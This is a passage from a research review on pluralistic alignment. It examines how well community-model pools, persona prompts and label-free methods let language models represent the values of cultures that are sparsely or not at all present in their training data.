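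Khan and colleagues also examined whether alignment on some issues predicts alignment on others. Models answered a 24-question survey of Hofstede's dimensions on behalf of 65 countries. The researchers grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using every smaller set of dimensions. Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the full grouping about as well as random groups would, but agreement rose above 0.8 (where 1 means identical groups) when they used more dimensions.

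Answers from real people followed the same pattern, so it isn't limited to models. The test is indirect, because it compares groupings of countries instead of a model's errors on different topics. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a model that matches a country on family life will also match it on religion or money. When researchers have only a few reference answers for a culture, they can't assume those answers represent the rest.

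To find a more robust way to read a model's opinion, Shen and colleagues compared three measures: the probability of an option's letter, the probability of the option's full text, and the share of repeated written replies that choose each option. They tested these on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, varying the style of the prompt and the order and labels of the options. The probability of the full text was the most stable measure on average, and larger models were more stable under all three. No measure was fully stable, though, and averaging over several prompts did not remove the effect of the options' order and labels. Stability alone is also not enough because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable without measuring anything.

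### Whether comparisons survive the noise

Noisy scores can still support comparisons if the noise affects both sides equally. Suppose that a country's score under a given question format is

score = a + b + e

where a depends only on the country, b only on the format, and e on the combination of the two. When a researcher subtracts one country's score from another's under the same format, b cancels out. If reversing the options costs every country five points, for example, the ranking doesn't change. The remaining error, e, does not cancel, but it shrinks with averaging. If it varies independently from format to format, averaging over nine formats cuts it to a third.

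A model's preference for certain positions in a list of answers makes comparisons between countries unreliable, because it does not affect all countries equally. For example, a model might pick the first option 70% of the time, regardless of what that option says. Suppose 80% of people in one country agree with a statement, and 20% in another do. The model looks closer to the first country when "agree" is listed first, and closer to the second when "disagree" is. Averaging over both orders puts the model at 50/50, equally far from both countries, which is the right result because its answers depend only on the order of the options.

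Comparing the same model on the same country before and after a change is safer because the model's response tendencies affect both scores. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They scored models with and without a country's name in the prompt, averaging the scores over nine combinations of prompt style and option format. Naming the country brought the answers closer to the survey in every case except the written replies of a small Llama model. The reported gain is an average over six countries that all have plenty of text (the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico and Egypt), so it may not hold for each of them.

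A claim that a method improved a model's answers for Egypt therefore deserves more trust than a claim that the model represents Egypt better than Nigeria, as long as the researchers averaged over several formats. But averaging can't remove a bias that all the formats share, such as the lack of a neutral option. Fine-tuning may also change how strongly a model prefers the first option, and that change could look like a cultural improvement.

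Neither comparison is possible for a culture with no reference answers. A researcher could see that a method had changed what a model writes on behalf of the Ankave, but not whether the new text was any closer to what the Ankave think.

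## Community models and the cultures outside their pool

*Modular Pluralism* introduced community models to pluralistic alignment as a way to fix gaps in a finished language model without retraining it. If the model serves a community badly, someone can train a small model on that community's text and add it to the system. This works even with a commercial model whose weights are private, because the system needs only the large model's answers and their probabilities.

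A culture outside the pool benefits much less from this design, because the system can offer it only other communities' comments and whatever the large model already knows.

### How the system works

The default pool has six community models, all built from Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights. The developers trained a LoRA adapter for each one on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. Most of this text is American. They made only one pass through each corpus, at a low learning rate, so the six models may still resemble one another.

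When a user asks a question, the community models write comments of up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words). The next step depends on the aim:

- For Overton pluralism, the large model reads all the comments and summarises them in one answer.
- For steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested group or value, then answers with that comment in view.
- For distributional pluralism, the large model answers once for each comment, and the system averages the results.

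The average is

d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the large model's answer distribution after it reads the comment from community i, and wᵢ is that community's weight. The weights add up to 1 and ideally match each community's share of the population. By default they are equal, so each of the six communities gets one sixth.

None of the six models learned from Nigerian text. To estimate how Nigerians would answer a survey question, the system uses a simple persona prompt, a line telling the model that it comes from Nigeria. Any difference between its answers for Nigeria and France starts with that line. The comments add a range of mostly American opinion.

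A bigger pool also takes more computation. The developers estimate that six community models add about 10% to the computation of a large model with 405 billion weights. That estimate excludes the large model's extra work in distributional mode, where it has to answer once per comment, so a pool of a thousand communities would require a thousand answers to every question.

### Gains by country

The developers tested the system on GlobalOpinionQA with pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 2 13B and ChatGPT. They assumed that OpenAI's davinci-002 was the pretrained version of ChatGPT but couldn't confirm it. They report that the Jensen-Shannon distance from national survey answers fell by 14.9% on average, with the largest drop for the United States (25.8%) and the smallest for Nigeria (9.3%).

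These two national figures are averages over the four model versions, measured against the large model alone. The table's last column shows the same calculation for the other countries, and the middle columns show the distances for the pretrained Llama.

| Country | Llama 2 13B alone | With community models | Average reduction, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.283 | 0.217 | 26% |
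| France | 0.327 | 0.257 | 23% |
| Germany | 0.331 | 0.255 | 22% |
| Japan | 0.361 | 0.283 | 20% |
| India | 0.296 | 0.254 | 19% |
| Argentina | 0.309 | 0.288 | 17% |
| Nigeria | 0.274 | 0.296 | 9% |

The same calculation for the average over all countries gives about 20%, so the 14.9% figure seems to be measured against a stronger baseline than the large model alone. It shouldn't be read as the midpoint of the national figures.

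The United States gained most, followed by the two European countries, as one would expect from a pool trained on American news and Reddit. With the pretrained Llama, adding the community models made the answers for Nigeria worse, and its distance went from the shortest of the seven countries to the longest.

That reversal is a change in distance of only 0.022, and the developers give no margin of error. The other three versions improved on Nigeria by 4%, 17% and 24%. The pretrained Llama's good starting score may not reflect much knowledge of Nigeria. A pretrained model tends to spread its probabilities widely, which brings it close to any country where opinion is divided.

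The steerable tests show a similar pattern within the United States. On OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, the large model must give a named group's most common answer. The system was 8.9% more accurate on average than the best alternative, and 12.8% more accurate for political parties, the groups closest to the pool's training text. With the post-trained Llama, the system raised accuracy for parties from 47.3% under a simple prompt to 54.1%, but lowered it for racial groups from 47.5% to 46.6%.

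### Adding a model for a whole continent

The developers recognised that their pool was centred on the West and tried to correct this. They divided CultureBank, a collection of cultural descriptions drawn from online communities, by continent and trained one community model on each part. Adding the Asian model to the original six reduced the distance for Japan and India by an average of 5.2%. Adding the African model instead reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. The developers report that the additions did not disturb the answers for unrelated communities, which suggests that the content of the new text mattered, not just the presence of a seventh comment.

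The improvement is small. A 6.7% cut from Nigeria's 0.296 in the table would give about 0.276, no better than the large model alone. Equal weighting may be part of the reason. If all seven models count equally, six sevenths of the answer for Nigeria still comes from comments by the original pool. For example, if those six comments lead the large model to give an option 70% and the African comment leads it to give 0%, the average only drops to 60%.

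Using the continental models alone did not help. With the post-trained ChatGPT as the large model, the average distance on GlobalOpinionQA was 0.316 for the original pool, 0.322 for the continental models alone and 0.300 for both together. The Llama figures are hard to use because the paper gives identical original-pool figures elsewhere for a smaller Llama. CultureBank may be the wrong kind of text for this test, since a description of table manners or wedding customs is little help in predicting how people answer a question on foreign policy.

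A continent is also a poor unit for a community model. Guatemala is usually counted as part of North America, so K'iche' culture would share a model with the United States and Canada. The Ankave would share one with Australia. The larger countries have far more online text, so the smaller cultures would probably have little effect on the model's weights. The pool would then nominally cover the Ankave, but the model's comments would reflect almost nothing about them.

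The patch test couldn't detect this problem because it scored the African model only on national averages for Nigeria and Kenya. Smaller units would help only where each one has enough text, and dividing CultureBank further would leave the smallest cultures with very little.

### How much of each comment reaches the answer

Even a community in the pool can be left out of an Overton answer, because the large model decides what to include in its summary. The developers measured this with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one passage implies another. They counted a comment as covered if it implied at least one sentence of the final answer. On average, only 51.2% of comments were covered. The figure was 57.7% for comments from the Reddit models and 44.7% for those from the news models.

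This is a lenient test. Even if a community's comment makes five points, one matching sentence is enough for credit. Several communities can also get credit for the same sentence if their comments say roughly the same thing, which seems to happen often. In a printed example about killing an injured animal to end its suffering, all six comments accept that doing so can be right.

In the final answers, 33.8% of the sentences matched none of the comments, so the large model had supplied them itself. In the animal example, its answer mentions people who believe that every creature has a right to live and that humans shouldn't decide when an animal dies. This is a familiar position in Jainism, and none of the six communities raised it. The large model can therefore fill some gaps in the pool, but only with views it learned in its own training.

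### A worked example of a missing group

The size of the error that a missing group causes depends heavily on whose answers a test measures. Suppose that a population contains three groups. Group A makes up 50% of the people, group B 30% and group C 20%. The shares who agree with some statement are 80% in A, 60% in B and 10% in C. Agreement in the whole population is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.60

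Now suppose that the pool contains perfect models of A and B but nothing for C. The remaining weights have to add up to 1, so they become 0.625 and 0.375, and the system's estimate is

0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.725

The estimate for the population is 12.5 percentage points too high. The error is much larger when somebody asks for C's own view. The system has to choose between A's comment and B's, because it must select the best fit and has no "none of them" option. At best it picks B's and returns 0.6 instead of 0.1, an error of 50 percentage points.

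In general, leaving out C shifts the population estimate by

error = w × (m − p)

where w is C's share of the population, m is the level of agreement among everyone else and p is the level in C. Here that is 0.2 × (0.725 − 0.1), or 0.125. If C makes up only 1% of the population and A and B keep their relative sizes, the error falls to 0.01 × 0.625, or about 0.6 of a percentage point. A survey of 1,200 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points at this level of agreement, so no comparison with the survey could reveal that C was missing. The error in C's own answer would still be 50 points.

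Changing the weights can't solve this, because any weighted average of A's 0.8 and B's 0.6 lies between those values and can't produce C's 0.1. Fitting the weights to the national result can make matters worse. In the original example, the system matches the true figure of 0.60 exactly if it gives all the weight to B, but it then ignores both C and A, which is half the population.

A developer who looks only at the population score might also have a reason to leave C out. If C makes up 1% of the population, true agreement is about 0.72. The estimate without C is 0.725. Adding C with the default equal weights lowers the estimate to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.50. The system would become far better at answering for C, but its description of the population would be far worse unless somebody also supplied the right weights.

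Setting those weights requires data. Census figures can give a group's size, but the groups in a pool don't always match the groups in a census. The weights can also be estimated from survey answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a method called P2P that does this for a set of simulated people, with separate weights for each country. It notes that P2P can predict answers to new questions only for countries with survey data. The method therefore can't be used for a culture without such data.

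The example favours the system by assuming a perfect model for every group in the pool. In practice, each community model writes one comment, which usually takes a side. A comment that gives C's majority view might lead the large model to answer close to 0, leaving out the 10% of C who agree. *Demographic Pluralism* criticises the system for representing broad communities but not the variation within them.

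The example is also too harsh because it assumes that the final answer follows the selected comment. But the large model's input also includes the group's name, so if the model has learned something about C, its answer may depart from B's comment and do better than 0.6. That improvement would come from the large model's own training, which offers little for an absent culture.

### How the method fared on health questions

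The largest independent test of the method is *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), which covers health. It contains 13,601 situations and 5,245 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as vaccination, organ donation and abortion. The researchers filtered these from existing datasets, including some that the developers of Modular Pluralism had used. They ran the original community models with eight large models, each in a pretrained and a post-trained version.

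The method did badly on Overton pluralism, where the score is the percentage of listed values that an answer covers. The main competing method, which just added the instruction "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives", scored higher than the community models with all eight post-trained models and six of the eight pretrained ones. With post-trained ChatGPT, answers covered 32% of the values using the instruction and 18% using the community models.

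Some of that gap comes from answer length. The inference model checks one sentence at a time, so a longer answer has more chances to match a value. ChatGPT wrote 11.6 sentences on average when following the instruction but 5.2 when summarising comments. Length probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because human annotators and GPT-4 also compared the answers directly, and neither found a clear advantage for the community models.

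Shetty and colleagues also looked for the stage at which values went missing. The six comments together covered 47.8% of the listed values, so more than half were absent before the large model began its summary. The final answers from post-trained models covered between 15% and 25%, so summarising the comments lost roughly half to two-thirds of the remaining coverage. A community's values can be lost at either stage, and adding a new model to the pool addresses only the first.

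One of Shetty and colleagues' cases concerned a person with a single kidney who wants to donate it. The system's answer left out religious belief and the donor's autonomy, and they found that none of the six comments had raised either point. Post-trained ChatGPT with the added instruction did mention cultural and religious objections, so the large model could raise them but left them out when it worked from the comments. For a culture outside the pool, using the system may therefore be worse than asking the large model directly.

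Swapping in the continental models raised coverage only slightly, from 15.2% to 17.6% with Llama 2 7B, from 23.8% to 25.1% with Llama 3 8B, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point with Gemma 7B. Shetty and colleagues list models for North America, South America, Asia, Europe and Oceania but none for Africa, so even the pool meant to add cultures lacked an African perspective on health.

The large model usually did better on steerable pluralism without the community models. When post-trained ChatGPT had to judge a situation in light of a named value, it was right 70% of the time with a simple prompt and 47% with the community models. A few of the Llama 2 models improved with the community models, but from very low scores.

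The method did best on distributional pluralism. On opinion polls, the community models brought seven of the eight post-trained models closer to the survey answers. For ChatGPT, the distance fell from 0.374 to 0.274.

This improvement may have little to do with the content of the communities' comments. Post-training makes models overconfident, and averaging six answers spreads the probabilities out again. In the earlier example, the population divides 80/20 and the model always answers yes, so the distance is 0.33. If one of the six comments changes the model's answer to no, the average becomes 83/17 and the distance falls to 0.04. The distance would fall by the same amount even if the comment changed the answer for a reason that nobody in that population shares.

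The published results suggest that most of the gain came from less certain answers. Shetty and colleagues report each model's entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as the probabilities become more even. In eight of the sixteen cases, adding the community models raised entropy by at least 0.4, and in all eight the distance on the polls fell by 0.027 or more. In the other eight cases, the distance never fell by more than 0.007, and in five of them it rose. This is a rough check, because the entropy figures cover moral dilemmas as well as the polls.

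The pretrained models support the same reading. Seven of the eight came closer to the poll answers without community models than their post-trained versions did with them. Much of what the pool contributed was therefore a spread of opinion that the large model already had before post-training. Restoring that spread helps distributional pluralism, and it helps every country a little, including those with no model in the pool. But it doesn't give the large model any information about which answer a missing culture would prefer.

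### Tests since, including newer models

The focus on health may not fully explain these weak results. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025) reran the system on its original Overton test with Llama 2 13B and measured 22% coverage, compared with 29% in the original paper. Their own persona-based system reached 30%. The rerun may have differed in details that matter, but the original gains seem sensitive to the system's setup.

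All these tests used old models. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, paired six newly trained community models with Qwen3-14B, a more recent open model. They asked for a range of views on social situations and scored how strongly the answers implied a list of reference perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system scored 39.2, level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 was explicitly told to give several perspectives, so community models can still be competitive when paired with a newer base model.

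Fu and colleagues give no score for Qwen3-14B without them, so it is unclear how much they contributed. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 with an explicit instruction. On a second test with questions from other sources, the system scored 0.389, below GPT-5.4 (0.441) and a prompted open model with 20 billion weights (0.421).

Fu and colleagues trained a single small model, with three billion weights, to produce many distinct views, and it proved a stronger alternative. It scored 46.7 on the first test, though it had an advantage because its training examples came from the same dataset as the test. Still, a developer who only wants a wide range of answers has less reason to keep a pool of seven models, since one model can produce them with less computation.

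None of this shows how the newer systems treat particular cultures. The first test by Fu and colleagues, like the Overton tests in *Modular Pluralism* and *VITAL*, takes its reference perspectives from a dataset that a language model wrote and people then reviewed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may favour the values of majority groups. If the language model had never learned a culture's view of, say, organ donation, that view is probably missing from the dataset, and the test won't penalise a system for omitting it.

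## Persona methods and the limits of imitation

A persona method needs only a name or a description, so people can apply it to a culture that no community model covers. Anyone can ask a large model how an Ankave villager would settle a quarrel, and the model will probably answer. Whether the answer reflects how the Ankave settle quarrels depends on what the model learned about them in training or what the user put in the prompt.

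### Four ways to describe a group

The shortest persona names only a country. A user can ask the model to answer as if it came from Kenya, or to predict how someone from Kenya would answer.

A demographic profile adds attributes such as age, gender, religion and ethnicity. *Demographic Pluralism* builds these profiles automatically. For each survey question, a language model chooses the relevant attributes, and the system looks up how common each one is in the country. It multiplies the shares to estimate the size of each combination, so if 52% of adults are women and 30% are Catholic, it estimates that 15.6% are Catholic women. A language model removes combinations that seem implausible, writes a persona for each remaining group and generates several viewpoints for it. The system then averages the answers. A small people can appear in these profiles if national statistics include it, but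 the plausibility check may remove a rare group that exists.

A third kind of persona describes a person's values instead of their identity. It might tell the model that God is very important to this person and that they think most people can't be trusted.

The fourth kind of persona is created new for each question. In EthosAgents, the persona system that Zhong and colleagues built for health questions, a reasoning model generates six personas from a scenario. Each has a name, a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty to defend, an emotion and a role in the situation. One example is a "Public Health Steward", a utilitarian who stresses the duty to reduce harm to the population. A smaller model writes a comment for each persona, and the main model uses these comments as it would use comments from community models.

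On the health questions in *VITAL*, EthosAgents covered more of the listed values than the community models did with all seven large models tested, and more than the unaided model with five of them. With Qwen2.5-7B, EthosAgents covered 44%, compared with 22% for the community models and 32% for the model alone. With ChatGPT, however, it covered 21%, compared with 27% for the model alone. Most of the benefit of using several personas came from the first three.

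A method can cover more ethical positions without covering more cultures. None of the six attributes is a culture, and Zhong and colleagues tested only in English. Their example about refusing a Covid vaccine uses utilitarian, libertarian, communitarian, deontological and care-ethics personas, which are categories from academic moral philosophy. An objection rooted in one people's customs would appear only if the reasoning model happened to generate it.

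### When the model doesn't know the group

Persona methods assume that the model has already learned a group's values and that a cue is enough to elicit them. If the model learned nothing about the group, it usually still produces a fluent answer, but the content can't be based on that group's values.

A persona's answer may come from a stereotype. The model may have read a lot of what outsiders say about a people and little of what its members say, as in the earlier example of the Russian respondent who supposedly disapproved of sex before marriage.

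It may also come from a neighbouring group. An answer about the Ankave could draw on descriptions of Papua New Guinea in general, or of the Baruya, a related people much better known to anthropologists. None of the studies discussed in this section tests directly for this substitution.

The third possibility, which has better evidence, is the model's default, the answer it would give if the prompt named no group. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, placed models' survey answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges societies from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. When they asked for a typical human's answers, the answers fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country's position on the map, but not all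 the way.

In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B to generate a persona for every possible combination of ten cultural variables, such as religiosity and national pride. The model also assigned each of the 93,312 personas a plausible country or region. Every combination appeared once, so the prompts did not favour Western values. Even so, most of the personas came from North America and Europe, and the United States was the most common country. The model seems to fill in missing details with Western ones.

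These results concern groups with plenty of text, or no particular group. A culture with less text would presumably be pulled further toward the default, but this is an inference from them.

### Country prompts on recent models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested country prompts on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country: Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Britain, Kenya, the United States, Argentina, Colombia, Mexico, India, Russia, China and French-speaking Canada. They prompted the models in four ways: naming no country, saying that the user came from the country, asking the model to answer as if it came from there, and asking it to predict how someone from there would answer.

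Each prompt's score was how much closer it moved the model's answer to the survey responses. If a model's answer was 0.34 away from Egyptian respondents' answers with the plain English question and 0.24 away with the country prompt, the prompt scored 0.10. The model gave only one answer each time, so no prompt could bring the distance to zero on a question that divided respondents. If a country splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, the best single answer is still 0.4 away.

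Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. It cut GPT-5.4's average distance from 0.34 to 0.27, while role-play cut it only to 0.31. Gemini's distance fell from 0.37 to 0.29, but Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions. Claude was the exception, ending at about 0.29 whichever country prompt it received. The difference between role-play and prediction shows that GPT-5.4 had some knowledge it did not use in role-play. The premise behind persona methods is therefore at least partly true for well-documented countries.

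The table shows how far the prediction prompt moved two of the models toward each country's respondents.

| Respondents | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (average) | 0.114 | 0.088 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.042 |
| Russia | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| United States | 0.025 | −0.012 |
| Canada (French speakers) | 0.018 | −0.030 |
| Britain | 0.010 | −0.020 |

Country prompts score highest where Western sources dominate least, but the score measures how far a prompt moves the model's answers toward a country's opinions. If the model's default answers are already close to British opinion, a prompt saying that the respondent is British can't improve them much. A high score for Jordan doesn't mean that the model ended up closer to Jordanians than to Britons.

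The gains also came mainly from a few subjects. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.187 on questions about religion and science, while Qwen3 got slightly worse on questions about democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in India than the survey found, missed the high trust reported in China, and placed several low-trust countries too close to the middle. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians were more optimistic about science than the world average, when both were less optimistic. The model may have applied one general picture of Latin America to both countries, although other explanations would also fit this last error.

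The models seem to represent each country roughly, and more accurately on faith than on courts and elections. Wedgwood and colleagues chose widely spoken languages and countries with many survey respondents, so even their hardest cases have a good deal of text. The representation would probably be less detailed for a people that few outsiders have described.

A model built for a particular language did not necessarily do better. When the models were asked to predict the Arab respondents' answers, the answers from Jais, an Arabic-focused model with eight billion parameters, moved slightly further from the respondents' own, while those from all four larger models moved closer. Jais is much smaller than the others, however, so its result is weak evidence about the value of training on Arabic text.

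### Groups within one country

National averages can hide large differences in how well a persona works for the groups inside a country. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Singapore, using 214 questions and 2,012 respondents from the World Values Survey. They defined 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, alone or in pairs, and required at least 30 respondents for a group's answer to count. Each model had to give the group's most common answer. For groups defined by two traits, such as age and ethnicity, GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time, and seven smaller open models averaged 45%.

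The open models were right for 49% of questions about Chinese Singaporeans aged 16 to 24, but only 38% for Malays aged 35 to 44. Part of that gap may be noise, since the Malay group had only 41 respondents and its most common answer could easily change with a different sample. Comparing larger groups gives a more reliable picture:

| Group | Respondents | Accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
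| Chinese Protestants | 327 | 49.4% |
| Chinese with no religion | 450 | 48.6% |
| Chinese Buddhists | 517 | 44.4% |
| Malay Muslims | 227 | 44.0% |

Chinese Buddhists were the largest of these groups in the sample, yet the models did almost as badly for them as for Malay Muslims, so belonging to the ethnic majority did not ensure good results. The models may have done best for people whose views resembled their Western default, but Tan and colleagues did not test this.

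They also fine-tuned the open models on survey answers, which raised average accuracy by 17.4 points on combinations of attributes that were not in the training data. For example, a model might learn how Malays answer and how people aged 35 to 44 answer, then have to predict the answers of Malays aged 35 to 44. The test used the same questions and many of the same respondents as the training, so the improvement shows that survey data are useful, but not that the models had learned these values before fine-tuning.

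Tan and colleagues report that the fine-tuning made accuracy more even across groups but widened the relative gap in the size of errors. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, the absolute gap between the largest and smallest error shrank slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070 of the answer scale. But errors fell proportionally faster for the groups that already had small ones, so the worst-served group ended up even further behind in relative terms.

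*Demographic Pluralism* makes a broader comparison across 131 countries, sorted into three tiers by income and development. In every tier, its personas came closer to survey answers than the community models did, reducing the distance by 9% to 16% on GlobalOpinionQA. The simpler methods did not always do worst in the poorest tier. However, income is only a rough guide to how much text a country has, and each of these countries had enough respondents for a survey.

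### Flattening and caricature

A persona can caricature a group by exaggerating its supposed differences from other groups, or flatten it by making all its members sound alike. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) looked for both problems in texts that five language models wrote as members of different demographic groups. Personas from marginalised gender and ethnic groups were less varied and relied more on recurring, possibly stereotypical patterns. The models also switched out of English in up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas, but in no more than 0.8% for any other racial group.

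*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes earlier findings that demographic prompts do not consistently bring a model's judgments closer to a group's, and can move them further away for some groups. It also cites Hu and Collier, who found that demographic attributes explain only a small share of the differences in people's subjective judgments. If so, even a model that interpreted every attribute perfectly could predict little about a person's judgments from a demographic profile.

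To make their value personas, Abels and colleagues had a language model turn each survey answer into a sentence about the respondent, such as a statement that they opposed homosexuality. The sentences predicted people's other answers more accurately when the researchers instructed the model to prevent wider inferences, such as that the person must be conservative about everything. Some of the stereotyping therefore depends on how the prompt is written, and careful wording can reduce it.

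Flattening a group into a single viewpoint also makes the imitation less accurate. *Demographic Pluralism* compared generating one viewpoint per group with generating several. For the groups whose real answers it could reconstruct, the average distance from those answers was 0.381 with one viewpoint and 0.267 with several. As with community models, some of that improvement probably comes from averaging. But removing the demographic descriptions while keeping several viewpoints usually made the results worse, so the descriptions also helped.

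### Drawing out values without labels

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) provide the strongest evidence that pretrained models already store the distinct values of different groups, in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They argue that a search for consistent answers can recover these values without human labels.

Their method starts with claims of the form "the majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as follows" and gives each claim a random label, true or false. It then measures how well a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. A search changes labels one at a time, mostly keeping changes that make the whole set more predictable, and repeats from several starting points. The most predictable set becomes worked examples in the prompt of an instruction-tuned model, which answers new questions on the group's behalf.

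On GlobalOpinionQA, Llama 3.1 70B picked a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time when given examples labeled by an unsupervised search, 71.2% with the correct survey labels, and 63.9% with only a persona prompt. The search therefore recovered real information about national opinion. Mahbub and colleagues then scrambled some labels to make the set less coherent without making it less accurate. Performance fell by about eight points in their main comparison, or about five based on their results by test fold, so the labels' consistency mattered as well as their accuracy.

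This is good evidence for the countries in the test (Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, Lebanon, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Russia and Turkey), but none of them is absent from training data. Results for Nigeria and Russia did not improve significantly over the plain persona prompt, and results for Brazil got worse, while those for Jordan and Turkey improved substantially. The labels the search produced were 89% correct for Germany, 77% for Nigeria and 72% for Pakistan, but also 87% for Mexico and 86% for Turkey. The amount of text about a country may explain part of this pattern, but not all of it.

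Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method does worst for populations with sparse or unrepresentative data. In their results, it did worst for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. A lack of text seems unlikely to explain the result for Britain.

Adding four human labels for each of these three countries, on the questions where the model was least certain, raised accuracy in all three, with the largest gain in Nigeria. The size of Nigeria's gain is unclear because the reported rise of more than thirty points from a baseline of about 50% is inconsistent with the reported final accuracy of 70%. The choice of questions seems to have mattered, since the same number of labels on randomly chosen questions gave an accuracy of only 42% for Nigeria. All of these runs used a single random seed, so the exact differences may not replicate.

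The human labels also made each country's answers more accurate but less coherent, so the most coherent profile the search had found for these countries was not the most accurate one. This is a serious problem for an absent culture, because a stereotype can be perfectly coherent, and so can a neighbouring people's values under the wrong name. If the model knew nothing about the Ankave, the search would still return answers that fit together, but nothing in the procedure would show whether those answers were the Ankave's.

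Results from smaller models give some support to this worry. Most of these models recovered only half to two-thirds of the benefit of correct labels on GlobalOpinionQA, and one seven-billion-parameter model did worse with the examples than without them on three of the four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model with enough value structure to draw out. They were writing about weak models, but the same should apply to a strong model that has learned little about a particular people.

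### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A persona is more likely to work if the prompt supplies information the model lacks. Abels and colleagues built such "value personas" from individual respondents to the World Values Survey, turning each person's answers to ten questions, on topics such as trust, national pride and the importance of God, into short sentences. The model then answered 35 other survey questions as that person, and the researchers averaged the results to estimate the country's opinion.

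The study tested twelve models on Britain and nine countries with unusual positions on the Inglehart-Welzel map, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova and Iceland. The value personas were usually more accurate than a country name or a demographic profile. Accuracy improved most for countries that are usually under-represented in training data, such as Ghana, and this narrowed their gap with countries like Britain.

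Adding the respondent's nationality made a large difference to demographic profiles but only a modest one to value personas. This suggests that the models relied mainly on the facts in the prompt rather than on what they had learned about Ghana. Sentences describing a person's values also worked much better than a list of their raw survey answers.

Even these personas gave answers that were less varied than real people's. Abels and colleagues corrected for this with

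q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) · exp(β r_k)

where p_k is the model's probability for option k, r_k is that option's position on the scale, and q_k is the corrected probability. Raising T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, but on its own this tends to drag the average answer toward the middle of the scale. The second factor, β, is set to keep the average where it was. The corrected answers matched the spread of human opinion much more closely. Choosing T requires some human answers, though they can come from other questions.

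For a culture with little text, this suggests an easier approach than training a community model. Most of the improvement came from the first few personas, so a short questionnaire given to a modest number of people might provide much of that benefit. A user could also state a custom or rule directly, as some NormAd stories do.

Nobody has shown yet that this works for an absent culture. Every country in the test had already taken part in the survey, and some of the 35 questions were closely related to the original ten. If a model is told how important God is to someone, it needs little cultural knowledge to predict how important religion is to them. But the improvement extended to most of the questions, so these easy cases can't account for all of it.

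The model may also disregard what it is told. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites research in which models sometimes replaced the position assigned to a persona with an attitude stereotypically associated with its demographic group. So even when a prompt describes an unusual view, the model may express the one it expects from that group.

Even when a model's output fits every fact in the prompt, the model must infer the rest from associations it learned elsewhere, and those associations vary between cultures. In tests by Abels and colleagues, an item on whether people put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. Ten questions from an international survey may also miss what matters most to a people. If the Ankave settle disputes according to obligations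 between particular relatives, a model is unlikely to infer this from their answers about national pride, so someone would have to ask them how they settle disputes.

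## The first explanation: too little text

The scarcity explanation rests on a short argument:

1. A model can express a culture's values only if it has evidence of them.
2. An absent culture supplies almost no evidence.
3. Text from other cultures is not an adequate substitute.
4. A model will therefore misrepresent an absent culture.

Nearly by definition, cultures absent from the training data supply almost no evidence. It is less obvious that a model needs this evidence, or that text from other cultures can't replace it.

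### Whether a model needs evidence

A model that had learned nothing about the Ankave could still get some of their answers right. Most Ankave presumably think that parents should look after their children, and a model's default answer would match theirs. The default is wrong only where Ankave opinion differs from it. Evidence about a group doesn't have to come from training either, because a user can describe the group's values in the prompt, as the value personas in the previous section did. So the premise holds only in a narrower form: without evidence from training or the prompt, a model can't predict where a culture differs from its default.

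### How performance changes with frequency

If the amount of text matters, models should do better on cultures that appear more often in their training data. Most developers keep that data private, so researchers usually test this on open models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the pretraining data of one OLMo model. A few, including the United States and France, appear far more often than most. The counts roughly follow a Zipf distribution, in which the tenth most frequent item appears about a tenth as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often.

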